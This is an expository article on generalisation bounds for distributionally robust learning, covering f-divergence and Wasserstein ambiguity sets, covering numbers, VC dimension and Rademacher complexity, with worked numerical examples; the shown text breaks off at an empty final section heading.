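# Generalisation bounds for distributionally robust learning: Rademacher complexity, chaining and covering numbers

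## What is a distributionally robust objective, and what does a bound for it promise?

Distributionally robust learning fits a model to perform well under every probability distribution close to the one that produced the training data. It minimises the average loss under the worst of these distributions, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the sample. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

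People use distributionally robust objectives for two different reasons. Some expect the data to change after training, because the population drifts or because someone tampers with the inputs. Others expect no change and only want protection against overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of a small sample. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit, holding with high probability, on how much worse a model does on the whole population than on the sample. The two reasons lead to different bounds.

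### From average loss to worst-case loss

Let $z$ be one example (say, a patient's test results together with the diagnosis) and $P$ the unknown distribution that produces examples. The learner has a sample $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ drawn independently from $P$. Each candidate model has a loss function $f$, where $f(z)$ is the model's loss on $z$. The loss class $F$ is the set of these functions, all with values in $[0,M]$. We can treat a model and its loss function as the same thing.

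The nominal risk of $f$ is its average loss under $P$, $R(P,f)=E_P[f(Z)]$. The learner cannot compute it without knowing $P$, but can compute the same average under the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each sample point. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the $f$ in $F$ with the smallest $R(P_n,f)$.

A low average can hide a lot. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognisers that work well overall and badly for people with minority accents. The remedy is to replace the single distribution $P$ by an ambiguity set $A_\rho(P)$, which holds all distributions within radius $\rho$ of the centre $P$, and to judge a model by its robust risk:

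$$R_\rho(P,f)=\sup_{Q\in A_\rho(P)}E_Q[f(Z)].$$

(The supremum, sup, is the largest value, or the limit of ever larger values if there is no largest.) The robust learner minimises $R_\rho(P_n,f)$, with the ball centred on the sample because the true distribution is unknown. The distributions in the ball depend on how we measure distance between distributions, and most of the literature uses one of two distances.

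### Reweighting the data

An f-divergence measures how unevenly $Q$ reweights $P$. Let $w(z)$ be the ratio of the probability of $z$ under $Q$ to its probability under $P$, and let $\varphi$ be a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$. The divergence is $D_\varphi(Q\|P)=E_P[\varphi(w(Z))]$, and the ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with $D_\varphi(Q\|P)\le\rho$. (The "f" in the name is this convex function; here $f$ already means a loss, so $\varphi$ takes its place.) The Cressie-Read divergences of order $k>1$ use

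$$\varphi_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},$$

which for $k=2$ is just $(t-1)^2/2$. As $k$ falls towards 1, large weights become cheaper and the ball grows.

If eight of ten losses are 0.1 and the other two are 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is 0.24. Suppose the examples can be reweighted, but no example's probability can be multiplied by more than five. The worst reweighting puts probability one half on each of the two large losses, which gives 0.8, the mean of the worst fifth. Duchi and Namkoong show more generally that if no probability can be multiplied by more than $1/\alpha$, the robust risk is the mean loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$. The learner doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to that subpopulation.

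With the $k=2$ divergence one can work out the robust risk by hand. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $P$. Since the weights average to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E_Q[f]-\mu=E_P[(w-1)(f-\mu)]\le\sigma\sqrt{E_P[(w-1)^2]}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

Equality holds when $w-1$ is proportional to $f-\mu$, provided no weight is negative. For the ten losses $\sigma^2=0.0804$, so a radius of 0.1 gives a robust risk of 0.367 and a radius of 2 gives 0.807. The worst-fifth weights, which give a risk of 0.8, have divergence exactly 2 and so lie in the larger ball. The optimum is slightly higher because it shifts some weight from the 0.7 loss to the 0.9 loss.

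An event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under every $Q$ in the ball, as *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) points out. When the ball is centred on the empirical distribution, the adversary (the usual name for whoever picks $Q$) can therefore only reweight the $n$ examples in the sample.

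### Moving the data

The Wasserstein distance removes that limit. Picture $P$ and $Q$ as two piles of sand. $W(P,Q)$ is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other, or formally

$$W(P,Q)=\inf E[\mathrm{dist}(Z,Z')],$$

where the infimum (the counterpart of sup for smallest values) runs over all joint distributions of $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ follows $P$ and $Z'$ follows $Q$. The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with $W(P,Q)\le\rho$. Many papers use a version that averages the $p$-th power of the distance and then takes the $p$-th root; the calculations here have $p=1$.

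*Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2018) gives a toy problem that shows how the robust objective differs from ERM. Examples fall uniformly between 0 and 1, though values up to 2 are possible. Model $f_0$ has loss 1 everywhere. Model $f_1$ has loss 0 below 1 and a large loss $\alpha$ from 1 upwards. ERM always picks $f_1$, whose training loss is zero. An adversary who can move the data raises the risk of $f_1$ most efficiently by moving the mass nearest to 1 up to 1. Moving everything between $1-m$ and 1 uses $m^2/2$ of the adversary's budget, so a budget of $\rho$ moves a mass of $\sqrt{2\rho}$, and the robust risk of $f_1$ is $\alpha\sqrt{2\rho}$. With $\alpha=10$ and $\rho=0.02$, this is 2, twice the robust risk of $f_0$.

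The cliff at 1 causes the trouble. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|f(z)-f(z')|\le L\,\mathrm{dist}(z,z')$ for all $z$ and $z'$, so that its value cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of distance. If the adversary moves mass an average distance of at most $\rho$, the average of such a loss rises by at most $L\rho$, and hence

$$R(P,f)\le R_\rho(P,f)\le R(P,f)+L\rho.$$

No finite $L$ satisfies the condition for $f_1$, and its robust risk grows like $\sqrt\rho$, much faster than linearly when $\rho$ is small. Many common losses do satisfy the condition. For example, a classifier's hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-y\,s(x)\}$ for a label $y=\pm1$ and a score $s(x)$, is Lipschitz whenever the score function is bounded and Lipschitz.

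(Both kinds of robust risk also have dual forms, in which a search over one or two numbers replaces the search over distributions. The proofs need them; the definitions do not.)

### Three promises

Similar-looking theorems about robust learning can guarantee quite different things. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) sort earlier work on Wasserstein balls by how the radius changes as $n$ grows. The radius stays fixed in work on adversarial training, where inputs may be tampered with no matter how much data there is, and shrinks to zero in work on overfitting.

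With a fixed radius, the promise concerns excess robust risk. Let $\hat f$ be the model that minimises $R_\rho(P_n,f)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. Since the average loss of $\hat f$ under any $Q$ in the ball is at most $R_\rho(P,\hat f)$, this covers every shift of size $\rho$ at once. It does not make the robust risk itself small. If the best model in $F$ has a robust risk of 0.8, the guarantee is $0.8+\varepsilon$, with any amount of data.

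With a shrinking radius, the promise concerns nominal risk: with high probability $R(P,f)\le R_{\rho_n}(P_n,f)$ for all $f$ in $F$, perhaps up to a small error term. Robustness here is a device for building a confidence limit. For the $k=2$ divergence with radius $\rho/n$, the calculation above turns the robust risk on the sample into the sample mean plus $\sigma_n\sqrt{2\rho/n}$, where $\sigma_n$ is the sample standard deviation. That is a mean plus a multiple of its standard error, as in any statistics textbook. (The 0.367 above is this limit for ten losses and $\rho=1$.)

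Wasserstein balls need a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ for the same effect, because the robust risk of a Lipschitz loss grows in proportion to $\rho$ rather than $\sqrt\rho$. The simplest proof makes the ball around $P_n$ large enough to contain $P$, but Kuhn and colleagues explain that in $d>2$ dimensions this radius can shrink only like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data. Newer proofs control the average losses directly and don't require $P$ to be in the ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) has a theorem of this type for linear models that predict a chosen percentile instead of the mean, with a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ and a guarantee that holds for all coefficients at once. For f-divergences, the simple proof fails when $P$ is continuous, because every distribution in a Cressie-Read ball around $P_n$ with $k>1$ is supported on the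 $n$ sample points, so the ball cannot contain $P$.

The last promise concerns one particular shifted distribution $Q$, such as next year's patients. Here one wants $\hat f$ to do nearly as well on $Q$ as the best model for $Q$, call it $f_Q$. Lee and Raginsky supply the link. For $L$-Lipschitz losses and any $Q$ in the Wasserstein ball, $R(Q,f)\le R_\rho(P,f)\le R(Q,f)+2L\rho$, because two members of the ball are at most $2\rho$ apart. Using the left half for $\hat f$ and the right half for $f_Q$ gives

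$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q)\le R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P,f_Q)+2L\rho,$$

and the difference of robust risks on the right is at most the excess robust risk of $\hat f$. The $2L\rho$ stays however large $n$ becomes.

This is the weakest of the promises. As Duchi and Namkoong note, nothing ensures that the robust model beats ERM on a shift that is not the worst case. In their simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points in five dimensions, with a tenth of the labels flipped, and tested them on data whose true separating direction had rotated by up to 180 degrees. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust model, with $k=1.5$, did best under large rotations. A rotation by an angle $s$ reverses the majority label on a fraction $s/\pi$ of the inputs, which for $k=2$ gives a divergence of about $3.56\,s/\pi$. They set $\rho=0.5$, so the rotated distribution leaves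 the ball at roughly 25 degrees. Any gain by the $k=2$ model beyond that angle is an experimental finding that no bound for the ball explains.

### The factor-two reduction

The fixed-radius promise follows from a single quantity, the uniform deviation of the robust risk:

$$\Delta_n=\sup_{f\in F}\left|R_\rho(P,f)-R_\rho(P_n,f)\right|.$$

Let $f^\star$ be the model in $F$ with the smallest $R_\rho(P,f)$. (If no model attains the minimum, take one that comes as close as you like.) Then

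$$\begin{aligned}R_\rho(P,\hat f)&\le R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)+\Delta_n\\&\le R_\rho(P_n,f^\star)+\Delta_n\\&\le R_\rho(P,f^\star)+2\Delta_n.\end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines use the definition of $\Delta_n$, and the middle one holds because $\hat f$ minimises the robust risk on the sample. So the excess robust risk is at most $2\Delta_n$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues start from the same inequality. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ambiguity set, and at $\rho=0$ it is the standard argument for ERM. If the optimiser doesn't reach the minimum on the sample, the gap is added to the right-hand side.

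The remaining difficulty is to bound $\Delta_n$, which can be much larger than its ordinary counterpart. In the earlier example of ten losses, replacing the 0.9 with another 0.1 lowers the mean from 0.24 to 0.16, but it lowers the mean of the worst fifth from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop five times as large.

The supremum is the other difficulty, since $F$ usually has infinitely many members and a bound needs some measure of the size of $F$. The sup norm measures the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any point, $\|f-f'\|_\infty=\sup_z|f(z)-f'(z)|$. It suits robust problems because two functions within $u$ of each other in this norm have average losses within $u$ under every distribution, including those that put mass where the sample has none. The model $f_1$ of the toy problem equals the zero function on every training sample, but their sup-norm distance is $\alpha$.

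The covering number $N(u)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $F$ lies within distance $u$ of one of them. For example, suppose $F$ consists of the functions $z\mapsto\theta z$ with $\theta$ and $z$ in $[0,1]$. The functions with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ most at $z=1$, so their sup-norm distance is $|\theta-\theta'|$. At scale $u=0.1$, the five functions with $\theta=0.1,0.3,0.5,0.7,0.9$ form a cover. Four functions are too few, because each covers an interval of $\theta$ of length at most 0.2. In general, $N(u)$ is $1/(2u)$, rounded up.

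The size of the cover grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each function averages $d$ such terms, each with its own $\theta$ and its own coordinate of $z$, a grid of five values per parameter gives a cover of $5^d$ functions, or nearly ten million for $d=10$. Kuhn and colleagues call grids of this kind impractical in high dimension. The bounds grow more slowly than the grid because they depend on the logarithm of the covering number, which is about 16 in this example.

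## Why is a guarantee for one fixed model not enough?

The learner picks a model after seeing the data, so a generalisation bound depends on the size of the loss class. We can already see how in the ordinary case $\rho=0$, where there is no adversary.

If someone fixes a model $f$ before seeing any data, its average loss on the sample is an average of $n$ independent numbers in $[0,M]$. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

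$$\Pr\big(|R(P_n,f)-R(P,f)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2/M^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R(P_n,f)-R(P,f)|\le M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the model's mean loss is off by at most 0.014. The inequality holds for every $P$, and this makes the bound only a little looser. For a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the central limit theorem gives a 95% margin of 0.0098.

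### A model chosen with the same data

Hoeffding's inequality requires the $n$ losses to be independent. If the learner uses the sample to choose $\hat f$, then $\hat f(Z_1)$ also depends on $Z_2,\dots,Z_n$, because a different $Z_2$ might have led to a different model.

If the model is chosen using the sample, its average loss on the sample can be as far from its risk as possible. Let $F$ contain every function with values 0 and 1, and let $P$ be continuous, so that no single point has positive probability. For any sample of $n$ points, $F$ contains a function that is 0 on those points and 1 everywhere else. Its average loss on the sample is 0 and its risk is 1, for every $n$. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, because samples whose average loss is far from the risk are rare for each fixed $f$, but every sample is of this kind for some $f$ in $F$.

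The class also contains the function that is 0 everywhere, which has the same sample loss as the memoriser but a risk of 0. ERM can't distinguish the two from the data, so it may return the memoriser, which has excess risk 1. Reweighting the sample doesn't help, because both have zero loss at every sample point, so every weighted average is also zero.

Much smaller classes can fail too. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, describe a distribution whose examples are infinite sequences of independent fair coin flips. Let the loss of model $j$ be the $j$-th flip. Any given coin shows 0 in all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, but because there are infinitely many coins, at least one does so with probability 1. The corresponding model has a sample loss of 0 and a risk of 1/2. However, every model has a risk of 1/2, so the excess risk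 of ERM is always zero. A small excess risk therefore doesn't always require a small gap between sample loss and risk for every model.

The quantity to control is the uniform deviation

$$D_n=\sup_{f\in F}|R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)|,$$

which is $\Delta_n$ at $\rho=0$. Uniform convergence under $P$ means that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the probability of $D_n>\varepsilon$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. A limit on $D_n$ covers $\hat f$ however the learner chose it, since it covers every member of $F$.

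### From a finite class to an infinite one

If $F$ has $N$ members, the probability that at least one of them deviates by $t$ or more is at most the sum of the $N$ separate probabilities. This is the union bound. The sum is at most $2Ne^{-2nt^2/M^2}$, and solving for $t$ as before gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_n\le M\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound rises from 0.014 to 0.030 for a million models and to 0.040 for a trillion. The union bound doesn't account for overlap between the bad events, but it's nearly exact when the models err independently. For a million independent coin-flipping classifiers, each with a risk of 1/2, the normal approximation gives a 95% limit on $D_n$ of 0.027.

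An infinite class makes the formula useless as it stands, and a cover repairs it. Suppose $f_1,\dots,f_N$ form a sup-norm cover of $F$ at scale $u$, with values in $[0,M]$. For any $f$ in $F$, let $f_j$ be a member of the cover within $u$ of it. Replacing $f$ by $f_j$ changes the risk by at most $u$ and the sample average by at most $u$, so

$$D_n\le 2u+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

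The first term is the approximation error, and the second is the union bound for the cover.

This example again uses the functions that average ten terms $\theta_iz_i$, covered by a grid of $1/(2u)$ values per parameter. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound behaves as follows.

| Scale $u$ | Functions in the grid | Approximation error $2u$ | Union bound for the grid | Bound on $D_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
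| 0.1 | $5^{10}$ | 0.200 | 0.031 | 0.231 |
| 0.01 | $50^{10}$ | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.066 |
| 0.002 | $250^{10}$ | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| 0.0005 | $1000^{10}$ | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.061 |

The grid in the third row has about $10^{24}$ functions, but its union bound is less than twice that of the first row. The best single scale balances the two terms, and chaining improves on this by combining covers at many scales.

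The bound also implies uniform convergence whenever the class has a finite sup-norm cover at every scale. Given $\varepsilon$, setting $u=\varepsilon/4$ makes the first term $\varepsilon/2$. Since $N(u)$ is finite and doesn't depend on $n$, the second term falls below $\varepsilon/2$ once $n$ is large enough. The rate is the same for every $P$.

### Thresholds on a line

A finite sup-norm cover is not necessary, however. Let each example be a number $x$ whose true label is "positive", and let model $t$ predict "positive" only above $t$. Its loss is $f_t(x)=1$ for $x\le t$ and 0 otherwise. Any two thresholds $t<t'$ give different losses at every point between them, so their sup-norm distance is 1, however close together they are. Below scale 1/2 one function can therefore cover at most one threshold, and no finite cover exists. (The constant function 1/2 lies within 1/2 of all of them. If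 the functions in the cover must themselves be thresholds, no finite cover exists below scale 1.)

Uniform convergence still holds. The risk of $f_t$ is the probability that $x\le t$, and its sample average is the fraction of the sample at or below $t$. Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the sample average converges to the risk uniformly in $t$. Banerjee (2010), in *Empirical Processes*, sketches a short proof for continuous $P$. The proof uses 99 checkpoints that cut the line into 100 intervals of probability 0.01 each. Any $f_t$ lies between the loss functions of its two neighbouring checkpoints, whose risks differ by 0.01. If the sample average is within $\eta$ of the risk at every checkpoint, it is within $\eta+0.01$ at every threshold. For $n=10{,}000$ the union bound over 99 functions gives $\eta=0.020$, so $D_n\le0.030$ for the infinitely many thresholds, the same bound as for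 a million arbitrary models.

So two functions that differ a great deal on a rare set of points can still be interchangeable for estimating averages. A sample cover measures distance accordingly, by the average difference over the observed points:

$$d_n(f,f')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|f(Z_i)-f'(Z_i)|.$$

On $n$ distinct points, the thresholds produce only $n+1$ different patterns of losses, because the losses depend only on how many points lie at or below $t$. A cover needs even fewer functions. With ten points there are eleven patterns, and the five thresholds with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points at or below them come within 0.1 of every pattern. Five functions also suffice at scale 0.1 for larger samples.

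In robust learning the sup norm still has one advantage, because two functions that are close in it stay close however the adversary reweights the sample. Sample distance does not guarantee this. If 100 of 10,000 sample points lie between two thresholds, their sample distance is 0.01, but an adversary who can multiply weights by five can make their average losses differ by 0.05. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) uses an intermediate choice, the largest difference at any observed point. This distance keeps the sup norm's advantage, and $n+1$ functions still cover all the thresholds.

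### Comparing two samples

The functions in a sample cover depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them. Two functions that agree on the sample may also differ widely under $P$, as the memoriser and the zero function do.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, solved the problem for losses with values 0 and 1 by imagining a second sample of the same size. Suppose some model's sample average is more than $\varepsilon$ away from its risk. If $n\ge2/\varepsilon^2$, the model's average on the second sample falls within $\varepsilon/2$ of the risk with probability at least one half, by Chebyshev's inequality. When it does, the two averages differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. So the probability of $D_n>\varepsilon$ is at most twice the probability that some model's averages on the two samples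 differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$.

The unknown risk has now dropped out, and only $2n$ points matter. Let $m(r)$ be the largest number of patterns that $F$ can produce on $r$ points. Models with the same pattern on the $2n$ points have the same two averages, so there are at most $m(2n)$ cases to check. For each case, shuffle the $2n$ points and deal them into two halves. The averages of the halves differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}$. The union bound over patterns gives

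$$\Pr(D_n>\varepsilon)\le4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}.$$

For thresholds, $m(2n)=2n+1$, so with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ the bound on $D_n$ is 0.107. That is more than three times the limit from the checkpoints, but the argument uses only the class's number of patterns. For the class of all binary functions, $m(2n)=2^{2n}$ grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks, and the bound exceeds 1 for every $n$.

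### The exact condition

The inequality suggests that uniform convergence depends on whether the logarithm of the number of patterns grows more slowly than $n$. For binary losses, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient when the logarithm is averaged over samples from $P$.

To show that the condition is necessary, they suppose that the average logarithm grows in proportion to $n$. Then for some fixed $q>0$, most samples of $2n$ points contain a subset of about $2qn$ points on which $F$ produces every possible pattern. If the $2n$ points are split at random into two halves, some $f$ in $F$ has loss 1 on the subset's points in the first half and loss 0 on those in the second. The other points are split evenly on average, so the average losses of $f$ on the two halves differ by about $q$. They can't both be close to its risk, however large $n$ is.

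Real-valued losses can produce infinitely many patterns on a single point, so one counts functions in a cover instead. Let $N_n(u)$ be the covering number at scale $u$ in the sample distance $d_n$. For a class with values in $[0,M]$, uniform convergence under $P$ holds if and only if

$$\frac{E[\ln N_n(u)]}{n}\to0\quad\text{for every }u>0.$$

Wellner (2005), in *Empirical Processes*, credits this theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1981), Pollard (1981), and Giné and Zinn (1984). The theorem needs a technical condition that makes the supremum a proper random variable and, for unbounded losses, it needs the largest loss in the class at each point to have a finite average. The root-mean-square difference over the sample would work as well as the plain average.

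Whether the condition holds depends on $P$. The class of all binary functions fails it when $P$ is continuous but satisfies it when $P$ is concentrated on 1,000 points. With 1,000 points, $F$ produces at most $2^{1000}$ patterns on a sample of any size, so the logarithm of the number of patterns stays below 694. The union bound then gives $D_n\le0.19$ for $n=10{,}000$, a weak guarantee that improves with more data.

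### Guarantees for every distribution

A learner who doesn't know $P$ wants a sample size that works for all distributions. For binary classes, such a sample size exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because a loss of 1 at the larger of two points forces a loss of 1 at the smaller.

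Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that $m(r)$ either equals $2^r$ for every $r$ or is at most $r^{d+1}+1$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. If $d$ is finite, $\ln m(2n)$ grows like $\ln n$, and the two-sample bound tends to zero at a rate that doesn't depend on $P$. If $d$ is infinite, then for any $n$ there are $100n$ points on which the class produces every 0–1 labelling. Let $P$ be uniform on these points. Some function in the class is 0 on the sample and 1 on the rest of the points, so $D_n\ge0.99$.

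Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* that the optimal sample size for binary classes is of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. The original two-sample argument gives an extra factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ on $d$, which chaining removes.

For real-valued losses, the fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension. At scale $\gamma$, it is the largest $m$ for which there are points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and levels $r_1,\dots,r_m$ such that, however the points are labelled high or low, some $f$ in the class satisfies $f(x_i)\ge r_i+\gamma/2$ at the high points and $f(x_i)\le r_i-\gamma/2$ at the low ones. For a bounded class, empirical means converge to their expectations uniformly over the class, at a rate that holds for every distribution, if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale $\gamma>0$.

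Consider all functions on the interval $[0,1]$ that are Lipschitz with constant $L$ and have values in $[0,M]$. If these functions can realise every high/low pattern on a set of points at scale $\gamma$, any two of the points must be at least $\gamma/L$ apart, since otherwise no function could change fast enough between them. For $\gamma\le M$ the dimension is therefore $L/\gamma$, rounded down, plus 1. With $L=M=1$ it is 11 at scale 0.1 and 101 at scale 0.01. The dimension grows without bound as $\gamma$ shrinks, but sample averages still converge to their expectations uniformly over the class.

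If only the dimension $d$ at one scale $\gamma$ is known, no general guarantee can bring the error below $\gamma$. Alon and colleagues proved that on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples reduce the error to $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and that some classes need that many. Earlier bounds had either a constant larger than 1 multiplying $\gamma$ or extra logarithmic factors in the number of examples.

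## How does Rademacher complexity measure the worst deviation over a class?

Covering numbers and pattern counts measure a class by the number of functions needed to represent it. Rademacher complexity, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, measures how well the class can match pure noise. Attach to each sample point $Z_i$ a random sign $\tau_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half each, independently of everything else. The Rademacher complexity of $F$ is

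$$\mathfrak R_n(F)=E\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau_i f(Z_i)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over both the sample and the signs. If the sample stays fixed and only the signs vary, the same average gives the empirical Rademacher complexity $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)$.

A class with one function has complexity 0, since each random sign has mean zero. For thresholds and two sample points, the possible loss patterns are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The largest signed average of the losses is 1 for the signs $(+,+)$, 1/2 for $(+,-)$ and 0 for the other two sign pairs, so the complexity is 3/8. Adding the missing pattern $(0,1)$ raises it to 1/2. The class of all 0–1 functions has complexity 1/2 for every $n$ if $P$ is continuous, because the sample points are then distinct with probability 1 and some function has loss 1 exactly where the sign is positive.

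*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) showed how to bound risk using Rademacher complexity for classes such as decision trees, neural networks and kernel methods. The proof has three steps.

### Reducing the problem to an average

Let

$$\Phi=\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)\big)$$

be the largest amount by which any model's sample loss understates its risk. McDiarmid's inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, shows that $\Phi$ is close to its mean. It applies to any function of independent variables in which changing the $i$-th variable alone changes the value by at most $c_i$, and it gives

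$$\Pr(\Phi-E\Phi\ge t)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

To prove it, reveal the sample points one at a time and update the expected value of $\Phi$ after each. The updates add up to $\Phi-E\Phi$, and each has mean zero given the points already seen. The later points are independent of $Z_i$, so two different values of $Z_i$ lead to updates at most $c_i$ apart. The $i$-th update therefore lies in an interval of length $c_i$, and by a lemma of Hoeffding's a mean-zero variable $X$ in such an interval satisfies $E[e^{\lambda X}]\le e^{\lambda^2c_i^2/8}$. Multiplying these factors and applying Markov's inequality to $e^{\lambda(\Phi-E\Phi)}$ bounds the probability by $\exp(\lambda^2\sum c_i^2/8-\lambda t)$, and $\lambda=4t/\sum c_i^2$ gives the result. (Probabilists call a sequence built from such updates a martingale. Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, also proves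 the inequality with martingales.)

Replacing one sample point changes every model's sample average by at most $M/n$, so it changes $\Phi$ by at most $M/n$. With $c_i=M/n$ the inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Phi\le E\Phi+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is Hoeffding's one-sided margin for a single fixed model, so the size of $F$ affects the bound only through $E\Phi$.

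### A second sample and random signs

The unknown risk $R(P,f)$ still appears in $E\Phi$. Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed it by imagining a second sample, and the same idea works for expectations. Let $Z_1',\dots,Z_n'$ be a fresh "ghost" sample from $P$. The risk of $f$ is the expected value of its average loss on the ghost sample, so

$$E\Phi\le E\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(Z_i')-f(Z_i)\big).$$

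The inequality holds because on the right the choice of $f$ may depend on the ghost sample, which can only make the supremum larger.

Now swap $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$ for some of the $i$. Both points come from $P$, so the expectation stays the same, but the corresponding terms change sign. The expectation is therefore the same for every choice of signs, and also for random ones:

$$\begin{aligned}E\Phi&\le E\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_i\tau_i\big(f(Z_i')-f(Z_i)\big)\\&\le E\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_i\tau_if(Z_i')+E\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_i(-\tau_i)f(Z_i)=2\mathfrak R_n(F).\end{aligned}$$

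The last equality holds because $-\tau_i$ has the same distribution as $\tau_i$. This step is called symmetrisation. Together with McDiarmid's inequality it gives the standard bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$R(P,f)\le R(P_n,f)+2\mathfrak R_n(F)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Running the proof with $-f$ in place of $f$ bounds the opposite deviation by the same amount. If each direction gets failure probability $\delta/2$, the uniform deviation satisfies

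$$D_n\le2\mathfrak R_n(F)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For thresholds, the complexity can be worked out almost by hand. With the sample points in increasing order, a threshold with $k$ points at or below it sums the first $k$ signs, so the supremum is the maximum of an $n$-step random walk, divided by $n$. For $n=10{,}000$ the walk's expected maximum is about 79, which gives $\mathfrak R_n(F)\approx0.0079$ and, at $\delta=0.05$, $D_n\le0.029$. The earlier bound, from counting patterns on two samples, was 0.107. The new bound is still about twice the true 95% limit, which is 0.0136 by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distribution.

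In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked this whole argument in the proof assistant Lean. They had to state a condition that textbooks usually skip, because a supremum over uncountably many functions need not be a random variable. Their theorem covers countable classes. It also covers classes whose losses depend continuously on a parameter, under mild conditions on the parameter space, because a countable subset then has the same supremum.

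For ERM, the factor-two reduction can be tightened slightly. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, note that its last step concerns only $f^\star$, a model fixed in advance, so a bound for a single model is enough. Using Hoeffding's inequality there bounds the excess risk by $2\mathfrak R_n(F)+2M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, whereas doubling $D_n$ would give $4\mathfrak R_n(F)$ as the first term.

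### Measuring complexity with random labels

In classification the complexity term has a concrete meaning. Suppose the predictors take values $\pm1$ and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The loss of predictor $g$ is then $(1-Y_ig(X_i))/2$, and Bartlett and Mendelson use this to show that

$$2\mathfrak R_n(F)=E\sup_g\frac1n\sum_i\tau_ig(X_i).$$

The right-hand side equals $1-2e$, where $e$ is the average training error of the best predictor when coin flips replace the labels. If the best predictor matches 55% of the random labels on average, the right-hand side is 0.10. If the class can always fit them perfectly, the right-hand side is 1 and the bound is vacuous. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which large image classifiers fit random labels perfectly, which suggests that the bound is vacuous for the full class of such networks.

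Since the empirical complexity also changes by at most $M/n$ when one point changes, McDiarmid's inequality lets us replace $\mathfrak R_n$ by $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n$. The bound becomes $2\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)+3M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, which depends only on observed data. Bartlett and Mendelson note that even a single draw of the signs gives a good estimate, but finding the supremum over $F$ is a hard optimisation problem for many interesting classes.

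### How much the argument loses

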